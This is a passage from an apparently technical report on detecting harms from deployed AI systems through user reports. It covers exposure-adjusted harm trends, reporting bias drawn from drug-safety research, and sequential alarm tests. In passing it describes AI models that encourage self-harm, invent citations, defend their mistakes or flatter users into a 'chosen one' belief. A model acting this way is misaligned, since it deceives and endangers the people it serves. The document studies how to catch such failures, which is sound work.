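| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

Comparing periods helps because constant errors cancel, such as when a labelling model misses the same share of cases every month. But if a source records 1% of cases one year and 2% the next, harm seems to double even if the true amount hasn't changed.

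Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to US conversations in which people seek help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is an answer that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Counts of news stories were a poor guide to the trend. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

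The researchers therefore estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week from reports of ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States. They multiplied this by OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to get about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiplied those totals by the share of unsatisfactory answers in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

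By these estimates, harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. The researchers classify the trend as "mitigating", although the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

The analyst also measures how uncertain the result is by giving each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many possible values for each quantity and counts how often each result occurs. With a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, "mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "escalating" 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" 31.6%.

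The weakest part of this case is the share of unsatisfactory answers. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is therefore probably much too high. The direction of the trend is more credible, because OpenAI also estimates that unsatisfactory answers in real use fell by 65% as it introduced its improved model and other safeguards. But this is OpenAI's estimate of its own progress, and the researchers had to assume that other companies' chatbots improved in the same way.

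The uncertainty calculation also wrongly treats errors in harm and exposure as independent. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad answers, so dividing harm by exposure leaves only that share. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests, and better data on the number of users would hardly strengthen it.

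The evidence is stronger for autonomous cars, because the harm figures come from a mandatory register. Companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and "mitigating" received 91% of the weight. The 2025 distance depends on what share of all autonomous miles Waymo, the largest operator, drives. The researchers averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

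Mengesha and colleagues also say an analyst should give no estimate if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, or if the experts can't agree. They gave none for wrongful arrests caused by faulty facial recognition in the United States. Campaigners had documented about two cases a year, and the only figure for searches was a total of some 60,000 by federal agencies over several years. That total excludes searches by state and local police, who make most of them. The true number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

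They also abstained for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. Recorded data breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50, while those in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. No source counts failed attacks, so the exposure is unknown.

A range of 100 to 1 is generous, since even much narrower ranges can leave the trend unclear. The researchers add a rule of thumb that the change should be at least as large as the uncertainty interval. The self-harm case doesn't meet it, because harm per conversation fell by a factor of 1.8, while the interval for each harm estimate alone covers a fourfold range, from half the estimate to twice the estimate. An outsider following this stricter rule would have abstained in that case too.

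## Separating defects from changes in who uses and who reports

Version B received three times as many reports of invented citations per conversation as version A. This is evidence that B is worse only if people used both versions in the same way and were equally likely to report failures. After a release, both assumptions are often wrong. A version's report rate is roughly its failure rate multiplied by its users' *reporting propensity*, the chance that a user who encounters a failure reports it. The failure rate depends on both the model and what people ask for, and the reporting propensity can change suddenly even if the model doesn't.

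### Other reasons for a higher report rate

| Explanation | Invented example | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Different users | Programmers move to the new version first, and they report more readily | Whether the difference remains among programmers alone |
| Harder tasks | The launch announcement praises long documents, so people upload longer ones | Rates for documents of similar length |
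| A more visible report button | A new app puts the button under every answer | Whether reports also rose for the old version in the new app |
| Publicity | A newspaper describes invented citations | Whether reports jumped that day, and whether many concern old answers |
| Expectations | People who expect a cleverer model report mistakes they used to ignore | Whether users who don't know their version also report more |
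| An organised campaign | A forum asks its members to file complaints | Whether many texts are similar but few requests are |
| Dislike of a deliberate change | The company shortens the answers, and users complain | Whether the reports meet the case definition |

Several of these can happen at once, because a launch often brings new users, new tasks, press coverage and a new app on the same day.

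An analyst has to judge whether a complaint about a deliberate change describes the change itself or a failure it caused, and should count the two separately. If a company shortens its model's answers, people who say the answers are too short are describing what the company intended, though they may be right that it was a bad idea. But if the shorter answers leave out a step that the user asked for, the model has failed, whatever the company intended.

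### Publicity and time since launch

Drug-safety analysts have studied publicity for decades. They call the extra reports that follow news coverage or an official warning *stimulated reporting*, and the resulting distortion *notoriety bias*. Some of the largest estimates come from a study of cholesterol-lowering statins and a rare breakdown of muscle tissue. According to Drug and Device Law Blog (2008), the study showed that bad publicity can more than double the reports about a drug, and that the effect can reach 500–600% between similar drugs with the same risk. The blog also quotes the study's more cautious key points, which include extent of use and marketing as possible influences alongside publicity.

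A broader study found a much smaller effect. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, examined 100 drugs about which the FDA had issued an alert. For 43 of them, they could also choose a "sham alert", a date five quarters before the real one on which nothing had happened. They compared reports in the two quarters before each date with reports in the two quarters after. Reports rose by at least half for 7 of the 43 drugs after the real alert and for 7 after the sham alert. The median change was 1% after real alerts and 9% after sham ones.

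The same researchers also counted reports of the particular side effects that the alerts named. Over four quarters, these reports fell by a median of 5% after real alerts and rose by a median of 59% after sham ones. Alerts seem unlikely to make people report less, and the choice of dates may explain the result. The sham dates came earlier in each drug's life, when its use was probably still growing. The year after each sham date also ended just before the real alert, so it may include the rise in reports that led the FDA to act. The study is good evidence that alerts don't usually cause a large rise in reports, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

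Hoffman and colleagues also list earlier studies that did find an effect of publicity, including a Dutch one on antihistamines and irregular heartbeats and an Australian one on a sleeping drug and amnesia. Most of these studied a single drug or group of drugs, which researchers may have picked because the publicity was striking. Publicity clearly affects reporting in some cases, but nobody can apply a standard correction for it.

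The evidence on time since launch is similarly mixed. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber wrote that British reports on a class of painkillers rose for two years after a drug's approval and then fell. This may be partly because British guidelines at the time told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years. Later researchers often treated this rise and fall, known as the "Weber effect", as a general rule.

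*The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) tested whether reports about a drug peak two years after approval and then decline, using 334,984 reports about 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about nine months and then stayed level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline, only six showed one. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a more recent study of three European treatments for a muscle-wasting disease, found the two-year peak for one drug but not the other two.

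The 62-drug study does not "debunk" the effect, although AdverseEvents (2014), the company that employed most of the researchers, announced that it did. The researchers had no data on how many people took each drug, so if use was still growing, the number of reports could have stayed level while the rate per user fell. They also point out that Weber found a decline only for mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant.

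If AI users behave similarly, novelty will affect complaints about tone or layout more than reports of dangerous advice. An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing the new version's first month with both the first month and the most recent month of the old version.

She can also look at how long people wait before reporting. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* studied a six-month period after launch in which drug companies' representatives visit doctors every two to four weeks. It calculated the share of reactions that reached the manufacturer within two weeks, both during that period and in the following six months. With a request identifier, a collector of AI reports knows exactly when the model gave each answer. If a newspaper story prompts people to look up old conversations, many of the new reports will concern answers from before the story, whereas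 a new fault will produce reports about answers given since it began.

### A difference without a defect

A change in users alone can make a new version look much worse. Suppose programmers send 20 reports of any kind per million conversations and everybody else sends 2, whichever version they use. Coding makes up 10% of the use of A and 50% of the use of B. The overall report rates are then

A: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 per million

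B: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 per million

B's rate is 2.9 times A's, although each kind of user reports exactly as often on either version. *Stratifying*, which means comparing like with like in separate groups, makes this visible. With 40 million conversations on A and 10 million on B, the counts are:

| | Conversations, A | Reports, A | Per million, A | Conversations, B | Reports, B | Per million, B |
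|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 million | 80 | 20 | 5 million | 100 | 20 |
| Other | 36 million | 72 | 2 | 5 million | 10 | 2 |
| All | 40 million | 152 | 3.8 | 10 million | 110 | 11 |

To get a single figure, the analyst can calculate how many reports B would have received if each group had reported at the rate it did under A. That gives 5 × 20 + 5 × 2 = 110. B did receive 110 reports, so the adjusted ratio is 1.

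The mix of users can also hide a defect. Suppose B doubles the report rate for coding, from 20 to 40, but coding makes up only 3% of its use. Its overall rate is 0.03 × 40 + 0.97 × 2 = 3.1, which is lower than A's 3.8.

Versions also need to be compared within short periods, because a new version's share of use grows during a release and the reporting rate can change at the same time. Suppose B handles 10% of conversations in the first fortnight of a month and 30% in the second, while total use stays the same. Users send 100 reports in the first fortnight and, after a newspaper story, 300 in the second. If A and B are equally good, B receives 10 reports and then 90, or 25% of the month's total, although it handled only 20% of the conversations. Comparing the versions within each fortnight removes the excess.

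Stratifying corrects only for differences that somebody has recorded. If programmers who use B work on larger projects than those who use A, and nobody recorded project size, the coding groups will still differ. Stratifying can also hide part of a defect when the model's answers affect the grouping. For example, if B's mistakes lead people to ask for corrections, its conversations become longer, and comparing only conversations of equal length would remove some of the difference that the mistakes caused. It is safer to group by things that the model's answers can't affect, such as the user's country or first request.

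### How much reporting bias could explain

Even after stratifying, the analyst doesn't know whether the people in each group report equally readily, but she can work out how large a difference in reporting it would take to explain the result. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple bound for this.

B handled 20% of the conversations but accounted for 150 of the 350 reports of invented citations, or 42.9%. Its share of reports was therefore 42.9 / 20 = 2.14 times its share of conversations. This ratio, *β*, also equals B's report rate (15 per million) divided by the average report rate (7 per million).

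A report rate is the number of failures per conversation multiplied by the number of reports per failure. Dividing B's rate by the average therefore gives

*β* = relative risk × (B's reports per failure / average reports per failure)

Here the relative risk is B's failure rate divided by the average failure rate. If B's users send at most *b* times as many reports per failure as the average, the last factor is at most *b*, and so

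relative risk ≥ *β* / *b*

With *b* = 1.5, B's relative risk is at least 2.14 / 1.5 = 1.43. If *b* could be as high as 2.14, the bound falls to 1 and the reports no longer show that B fails more often than average.

The average includes B, so the ratio of B's failure rate to A's is larger than the bound. If B's failure rate is 1.43 times the average and B handles a fifth of conversations, A's must be 0.89 times the average, which makes B's rate 1.6 times A's. But *β* is uncertain. The lower 95% limit for B's share of reports is about 37.7%, which gives a *β* of 1.88 and lowers the bound to 1.26.

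The bound also doesn't identify the cause. In the example with programmers, *β* is 2.1. If coding tasks fail more often, B's users do meet more failures than average, as the bound correctly indicates, but the excess comes from their tasks, not from the version. The analyst should stratify first and apply the bound within each group.

### Why reports alone can't reveal the bias

Reports contain no information about failures that nobody reported, so very different situations can produce the same data:

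| | Failures per million conversations | Share that users report | Reports per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Version B, if it is worse | 1,500 | 1% | 15 |
| Version B, if its users report more | 500 | 3% | 15 |

More reports won't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same number however long the analyst waits. She has to choose *b* by judgement or find it from other data.

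Dai and colleagues used real mortgage application records to simulate how far *b* can vary. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income, and then simulated which refused applicants would complain. When people with healthy finances were the most likely to report, no group had more than 1.4 times the average number of reports per harm. When every refused applicant complained, the maximum was 2.3, because some groups included many people whose refusal did not count as harm. When people with the worst finances were the most likely to report, the maximum was 2.7. They could calculate these figures only because they had the full records and had decided themselves who would report.

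Either of the two higher figures could explain B's citation reports. But they are the most extreme values among 115 groups, and 95% of groups were below 1.5 and 1.8 respectively. An analyst who had one version in mind from the start might reasonably assume a smaller *b* than one who picked the worst of a hundred versions.

False reports can sometimes be easier to bound than *b*. For reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccines, Dai and colleagues assumed that no group would send false reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. If so, any group with more than twice its expected share of reports must include some real cases. Men aged 18 to 29 had more than three times their expected share. This shows only that some of their cases were real, but later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

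Medicine can also check reports against an outside source of failure rates, which AI developers seldom have. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* compared ratios from reports of infections in people taking multiple sclerosis drugs with rates from controlled trials, where staff look for infections in every patient. Trial rates existed for only a few combinations of drug and infection. The paper suggests that doctors may have been more likely to report one dangerous brain infection because the press had covered it so heavily.

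### A staged release as an experiment

The best way to avoid most of these problems is to choose at random who gets the new version. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the new version to some users first. If it picks them at random and runs both versions on the same days, the two groups should have a similar mix of tasks, use the same report button and see the same news coverage. The app should show both groups the same product name, so that nobody expects more of one version than the other.

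The lottery should assign a version to each person rather than to each conversation, since someone who keeps switching between versions may notice and may carry one version's mistakes into a conversation with the other. If people can switch back, the analyst should still count them in the group they started in. For example, if the 10% of B's users who met the most failures went back to A, counting only those who stayed would make B look better than it is.

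Small early stages can't reveal rare failures. If B receives 1% of 50 million monthly conversations, it handles 500,000. At 15 citation reports per million, B would draw seven or eight reports a month, compared with two or three at A's rate, and chance alone could produce a difference of this size. B may also run on fewer or newer servers than A during the trial, in which case a fault in the serving system would look like a flaw in the weights. A developer also can't hide the version from companies that choose it by its dated name.

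Random assignment can't prevent the version itself from changing how people report. Suppose versions A and B invent citations equally often, but B adds a link to each one. Even if the two groups of users are identical and don't know which version they have, B's users report three times as many false citations because they can check each one with a click. A version that confidently defends its mistakes may receive fewer reports than one that admits them. The experiment shows that the version caused more reports, but somebody has to examine the answers to learn whether it caused more failures.

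### When random assignment isn't possible

If the developer has moved only some users from A to B, an analyst can compare the change in their reports with the change among users who stayed on A. Suppose free users move on 1 September and business customers stay. Reports per million rise from 4 to 9 among free users and from 2 to 3 among business customers. If both rates would have risen by the same factor without the move, 1.5, the free users' rate would have reached 6, so the move accounts for 3 reports per million. If both would have risen by the same amount, 1, the free users' rate would have reached 5, so the move accounts for 4. Neither calculation works if news of the release reached mainly the users who moved.

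The analyst can test the method by repeating it for dates when nothing changed, as the study of FDA alerts did with its sham dates. If free users' reports often rise by half relative to business customers' in an ordinary month, the September rise is weak evidence of a defect. She should choose dates from a similar stage of a release, since the drug study shows how much an earlier stage can differ.

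Another useful check is whether complaints that the update shouldn't affect also increase. If reports about forgotten passwords rise by half after the release, people are probably reporting more of everything. But publicity often concerns one particular failure. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of statins in which FDA warnings increased reports of the side effects most closely linked to the drugs without increasing reports in general. A story about invented citations would likewise leave complaints about passwords unchanged, and the check would wrongly suggest that people's reporting habits hadn't changed. The check can also make a defect look like increased reporting when the defect causes the supposedly unrelated complaints, as when one bug also drained users' usage limits.

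Scoring a random sample of conversations also shows how many failures go unreported, which gives an estimate of *b*, but the sample again has to be large. People would have to score about 15,700 conversations on each version to distinguish 500 failures per million conversations from 1,500 with 80% power. Dai and colleagues suggest a step that takes less work, verifying a sample of the reports. This shows how many reports are mistaken, which is enough to expose many campaigns, but it doesn't show how many failures go unreported.

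A developer can also measure, for all users and not only those who file reports, how often they ask for a second answer and how soon they stop using the model. If users of B retry more often or leave sooner, they may be less satisfied. But people may also retry because they enjoy seeing another version of a poem, or leave because the holidays have begun. They may return more often to a model that flatters them, so a harmful change could improve retention. These measures can also miss defects that users don't notice, such as false citations.

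### Designing a system around how people report

A collector can influence reporting as well as correct for it. In their position paper, Dai and colleagues list choices that are likely to affect who reports. A button beside each answer reaches people at the moment of failure, whereas an advertisement on social media may reach mostly those who are already angry. A collector could pay for reports that prove true, though this might attract people who invent failures. It could also publish a summary of the leading complaints to encourage others to contribute. But if users read that invented citations are this month's main complaint, they may start checking citations and report more invented ones even if the model hasn't changed.

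In a 2025 workshop abstract, Dai and colleagues treat this as a problem of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape people's choices. They set out two tasks, which are to design rewards that produce useful reports and to draw reliable conclusions from reports that are not a random sample of users' experiences. They sketch a broad model of how users interact with a reporting system and give some minimal examples, but they describe the work as in progress and don't yet specify which reward a collector should offer.

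A collector can run an experiment by showing a more prominent report button to a random half of each version's users. If this doubles the reports on both versions, the button doesn't distort the comparison between them. If it doubles reports on version A and quadruples them on version B, either many failures on B were going unreported under the old design, or B's users are now reporting things that aren't failures. The collector can check a sample of the extra reports to find out which.

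### Whether scanning every conversation is enough

A developer might avoid all these difficulties by having a model read every conversation. The scan includes people who never complain, so the developer doesn't have to estimate reporting propensity. The developer also knows exactly how many conversations the scan covers, and a forum campaign can't easily distort it. At the price Anthropic's researchers gave for their tool Clio, processing all 50 million conversations on A and B would cost about $24,000, which isn't prohibitive.

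This argument is convincing for failures that anyone could recognise from the text. A simple program can find Thai characters in English answers faster and more completely than users can report them. Invented citations are harder to detect. Suppose B invents citations in 1,500 of every million conversations and A in 500, and a scanner finds 80% of these cases. The scanner then correctly flags 800 more conversations per million for B than for A. If it also wrongly flags 1% of A's other conversations and 1.1% of B's, perhaps because B writes in a more academic style, B gets about 1,000 more wrong flags per million. The scanner's errors would then add more to the difference in flags between A and B than the defect does. A scanner built on a model similar to the one being checked may also classify that model's invented citations as real.

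Many failures don't appear in the conversation. A scribe's note that wrongly gives a dose at noon looks normal to anyone who wasn't in the room. Dai and colleagues give another example of what a report might contain, in which someone writes that a model has been telling their partner for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". The person reporting sees the harm, but the partner using the model may be delighted with the conversations, and a scanner that reads them one at a time may classify each as merely odd.

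Scanning also requires access to the conversations. A hospital, a regulator or a charity can collect reports about a model it doesn't run, but it can't read everyone's chats, and many users would object if the developer let it. Even for the developer, the two methods work better together. Reports can show what kind of failure to look for, and a scan with a checked error rate can then estimate how common that failure is among people who never reported it.

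## Raising an alarm while reports are still arriving

The comparisons so far used a complete month of reports. Waiting for the month to end may leave a faulty version running for weeks, so an analyst will want to check the reports every day and act as soon as the evidence is strong. But an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data, and repeating it produces too many false alarms.

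### Why daily checks mislead

Suppose versions A and B are equally good, and the analyst tests for a difference every day at the 5% level. On the first day she has a 5% chance of a false alarm. On the second day she tests both days' reports together. Half of them are new, so chance has another opportunity to produce a low p-value, and the probability of at least one false alarm rises to 8%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives this probability for trials that compare two equally good treatments:

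| Tests so far | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

If she never stops testing, a false alarm is certain to come eventually.

Pocock's remedy is a stricter significance level for each test, about 1% for ten tests and 0.75% for twenty. In one of his examples, doctors compared two drug combinations for lymphoma and planned five analyses. After the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 53% of patients on one combination and 34% on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would be significant in a single test. But the threshold for five tests is 0.0158, so Pocock treats the result as inconclusive. The US health agency CDC required a one-sided p-value below 0.0048 for weekly checks of Covid-19 vaccines over two years.

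Pocock's method requires the analyst to fix the number of tests in advance, but *anytime-valid* methods let her look as often as she likes and stop at any time. Johari and Pekelis (2015) developed p-values of this kind in *Always Valid Inference*, for companies that compare two versions of a website and keep checking the results. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method that Adobe later built into its platform for such experiments.

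*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and ran a test after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while anytime-valid ones kept the rate below 5%. *Who Drifted* (2026) found the same problem in monitoring AI systems. An ordinary test repeated on recent data, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An anytime-valid test raised false alarms in about 3%.

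### Ten thousand comparisons

Testing many groups increases the number of false alarms, just as testing many times does. With 10 versions, 20 configurations and 50 types of failure, there are 10,000 combinations to test. If no defect exists, about 500 of them will still cross a 5% threshold at a single look.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm, *α*, by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 tests at or below 10%, the analyst allows each test a 0.001% chance of one. The correction works even when groups overlap, as "version B" and "version B in Ireland" do.

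In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues combine this correction with tests that an analyst can update after every report. Their null hypothesis is that a group's share of reports is no more than *β* times its share of use:

*μ* ≤ *βμ*⁰

Here *μ* is the group's share of reports and *μ*⁰ is its share of use. Version B handles 20% of conversations, so with *β* = 1.5 the null hypothesis is that at most 30% of the reports of invented citations come from B. An analyst would choose 1.5 if she thought B's users might send up to 1.5 times as many reports per failure as the average user.

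### Counting with a moving threshold

One of their tests counts the reports from the group and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold that moves with the total number of reports, *t*:

threshold = *tβμ*⁰ + *C*√(2.07*t* × ln(*N*(2 + log₂*t*)² / *α*))

*N* is the number of groups. The term *tβμ*⁰ is the largest number of reports the group should send on average under the null hypothesis. The rest is a safety margin for chance, repeated looks and multiple groups. With *C* = ½ and *α* = 0.1, version B triggers an alarm at these counts:

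| Reports so far | 30% of them | Alarm count, 1 group | Alarm count, 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 49 | 59 |
| 350 | 105 | 141 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,201 | 3,297 |

B accounted for 150 of the month's 350 citation reports. That is enough for an alarm if the analyst was watching only B, but too few if she was watching 10,000 groups. A single ordinary test at the same 10% level would need only about 116 reports from B.

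Setting *C* = ½ guarantees the false-alarm rate for any number of reports. Dai and colleagues also try a smaller value, √(*βμ*⁰(1 − *βμ*⁰)), which gives earlier alarms. With the smaller value, the guarantee is approximate and can fail when there are few reports, so they don't allow an alarm until a minimum number has arrived.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

The other test works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with €1 and bets on each new report coming from B, at odds that would be fair if B's share were exactly 30%. If her stake is *λ*, a number from 0 to 1, her money is multiplied by 1 + 0.7*λ* when the report comes from B and by 1 − 0.3*λ* when it doesn't. The test records the logarithm of her money, *ω*:

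*ω*ₜ = *ω*ₜ₋₁ + ln(1 + *λ*ₜ(*x*ₜ − *βμ*⁰))

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if report *t* comes from the group and 0 otherwise. After each report the stake also changes:

*λ*ₜ₊₁ = *λ*ₜ + 2.22 × *z*ₜ / (1 + *z*₁² + … + *z*ₜ²), where *z*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − *βμ*⁰) / (1 + *λ*ₜ(*x*ₜ − *βμ*⁰))

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. The stake therefore rises after a report from the group and falls after any other, by less and less as reports accumulate. The analyst may start with any stake, as long as she always sets it before seeing the report. Starting at 0.4, four reports might go like this:

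| Report | From B? | Stake | Money multiplied by | Money | *ω* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.40 | 1.28 | €1.28 | 0.25 |
| 2 | No | 1.00 | 0.70 | €0.90 | −0.11 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.36 | 1.25 | €1.12 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.70 | €1.91 | 0.64 |

After the first report, *z* is 0.7 / 1.28 = 0.547. The new stake would be 0.4 + 2.22 × 0.547 / (1 + 0.299) = 1.33, but it is capped at 1.

If B's share of reports is really 30% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the analyst can't expect to gain money. Ville's inequality implies that someone who starts with €1 then has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching €10. With *α* = 0.1 and one group, she raises the alarm at €10. With *N* groups, she bets separately on each and raises the alarm for any group whose money reaches €*N*/*α*. On the logarithmic scale the threshold is ln(*N*/*α*), and it stays the same however many reports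 arrive.

### What a higher threshold costs

Testing 10,000 groups instead of one raises the betting threshold from ln 10 = 2.3 to ln 100,000 = 11.5, which makes the wait at most five times as long. The next table gives the approximate number of reports needed with *β* = 1.5 if the analyst knew the best stake from the start. In practice the wait is longer, because the analyst has to estimate the stake from the reports.

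| Version's share of use | Its share of reports | Reports needed, 1 group | Reports needed, 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.9% | 62 | 310 |
| 20% | 35% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 2.1% | 1,900 | 9,300 |

The top row describes the invented citations. At 350 citation reports a month, the wait is about five days for one group and 27 days for 10,000. But the size of the excess matters more than the number of groups. If B's share of reports were 35%, the analyst would wait longer with one group than with 10,000 groups at 42.9%. A version with a small share of use is even harder to detect, even though its share of reports exceeds its share of use by the same factor as B's in the top row.

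The choice of *β* also has a large effect on how many reports a test needs. In one of the mortgage simulations by Dai and colleagues, where financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints at *β* = 1.2 and about 16,400 at *β* = 1.8. The counting test with *C* = ½ needed about 2,000 at *β* = 1.2 and never raised an alarm within 40,000 at *β* = 1.8. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low *β* and then repeating the test on the same reports with higher values, which doesn't invalidate the test.

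An analyst can detect version-wide defects sooner by dividing *α* unequally among the combinations. Suppose she reserves half of it for the 500 combinations of version and failure type, and the other half for the 10,000 combinations that also include the configuration. The threshold is then ln(500 / 0.05) = 9.2 for whole versions and ln(10,000 / 0.05) = 12.2 for single configurations, instead of 11.5 for both. A defect that affects a single configuration triggers an alarm only slightly later.

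The team should choose *α* based on how many false alarms it can handle. If it starts a new set of tests with *α* = 0.1 for each of twelve releases a year, it should expect at most about 1.2 false alarms a year. Lowering *α* to 0.01 raises the threshold by 2.3, the same increase as from testing ten times as many groups.

### Replaying the US vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on the reports of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, submitted to the US vaccine reporting system after Covid-19 vaccinations. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, set *α* to 0.1, and ran the tests on the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. In every run, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to trigger an alarm.

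| Test | *β* = 2 | *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 reports (22 February) | 70 reports (30 March) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 80 reports (5 April) |
| Counting, full guarantee | 69 reports (28 March) | 111 reports (20 April) |

At *β* = 2, the betting test also flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The alarm dates depend partly on the order in which the reports happened to arrive. When the researchers put the reports in 100 random orders, the betting test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of them. The approximate counting test did so in all 100, and the counting test with the full guarantee did so in about 20.

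The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which reaction to look for. They note that case studies from early 2021 might have drawn attention to myocarditis at the time. If they had watched 1,000 possible reactions in the same 29 groups, the betting threshold would have risen from 5.7 to 12.6 and the alarm would have come later.

They also had to estimate part of the exposure. Official figures gave vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together, so they multiplied the two shares. If 10% of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and 48% were male, the estimated share of young men would be 4.8%. If the true share was 6%, because young men were more willing than young women to get vaccinated, the test would flag them too easily. If it was 3.5%, the test would be slower than necessary to flag them.

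Monitoring with medical records shows how much the choice of groups matters. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) checked 23 serious outcomes every week among 10.2 million members of US health plans. It compared the first three weeks after vaccination with the next three, and no outcome had met the criteria for a signal by 26 June 2021, according to the US research centre CIDRAP. But HealthPartners, one of the health plans, reports that the study found 6.3 additional cases of myocarditis per million doses in the first week among people aged 12 to 39. The broader comparison had diluted this excess by combining all ages and all three weeks.

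### Allowing some false alarms

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. A team that can investigate twenty leads may prefer to limit the share of leads that are false (the *false discovery rate*). *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes a rule for doing this with bets. The analyst ranks the groups from most money to least, finds the largest number *k* for which the group in place *k* has at least €*N*/(*αk*), and flags the top *k* groups.

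With 10,000 groups and *α* = 0.1, a single group still needs €100,000 to be flagged on its own. But if twenty groups have at least €5,000 each, the rule flags all of them, and on average no more than 10% of flagged groups will be false leads. This suits server faults, which often cause several kinds of failure on several versions at once. According to *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025), the limit is actually *α* multiplied by the share of groups that have no defect, so it falls to 9% if 1,000 of the 10,000 groups have defects.

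The rule can fail when groups influence one another over time. Suppose a newspaper story reaches Irish users on Monday and German users on Tuesday. Bets on the German reports may be fair given only those reports, but unfair given the Irish reports from the day before. An analyst who uses the Irish reports to decide when to stop betting on the German ones may then exceed the promised rate of false leads. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule remains valid if past reports affect new ones only through factors the test accounts for. When an analyst can't be sure of that, the Bonferroni correction is safer because it doesn't depend on how the groups are related.

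### How vaccine authorities watch for signals

Vaccine authorities often use a different test, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares the number of cases so far, *c*, with the number expected from past rates, *e*. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the procedure. At each look, the analyst finds the level of risk that best fits the data and calculates how much better it fits than no extra risk. For counts of rare events, when *c* is larger than *e*, this gives

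log-likelihood ratio = *c* ln(*c*/*e*) − (*c* − *e*)

Ten cases where four were expected give a ratio of 3.2, and eleven give 4.1. The analyst raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a critical value. She calculates this value before monitoring starts, using *α*, the planned number of looks, and the number of cases she expects at each look. If the critical value were 3.5, the eleventh case would trigger the alarm.

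To use this test, a developer could multiply the new version's number of conversations by the old version's report rate to get *e*. The test would then work even after all users had moved to the new version. But anything else that had changed since the old rate was measured, such as a more visible report button, would also affect the result. In an early trial of the US system, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although previous studies had led the researchers to expect the opposite. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizure rates had changed over time, most likely because data collection had improved. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* accordingly treats comparisons with past rates as a rapid screening method.

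*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) added safeguards to the test when applying it to past records month by month. A signal required at least two cases and a risk above a set margin. The study also monitored an intestinal condition that vaccines were not thought to cause, and found no signal for it. The earliest signal for myocarditis was dated 30 September 2021, before the Korean authorities took action.

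### What breaks the tests in AI use

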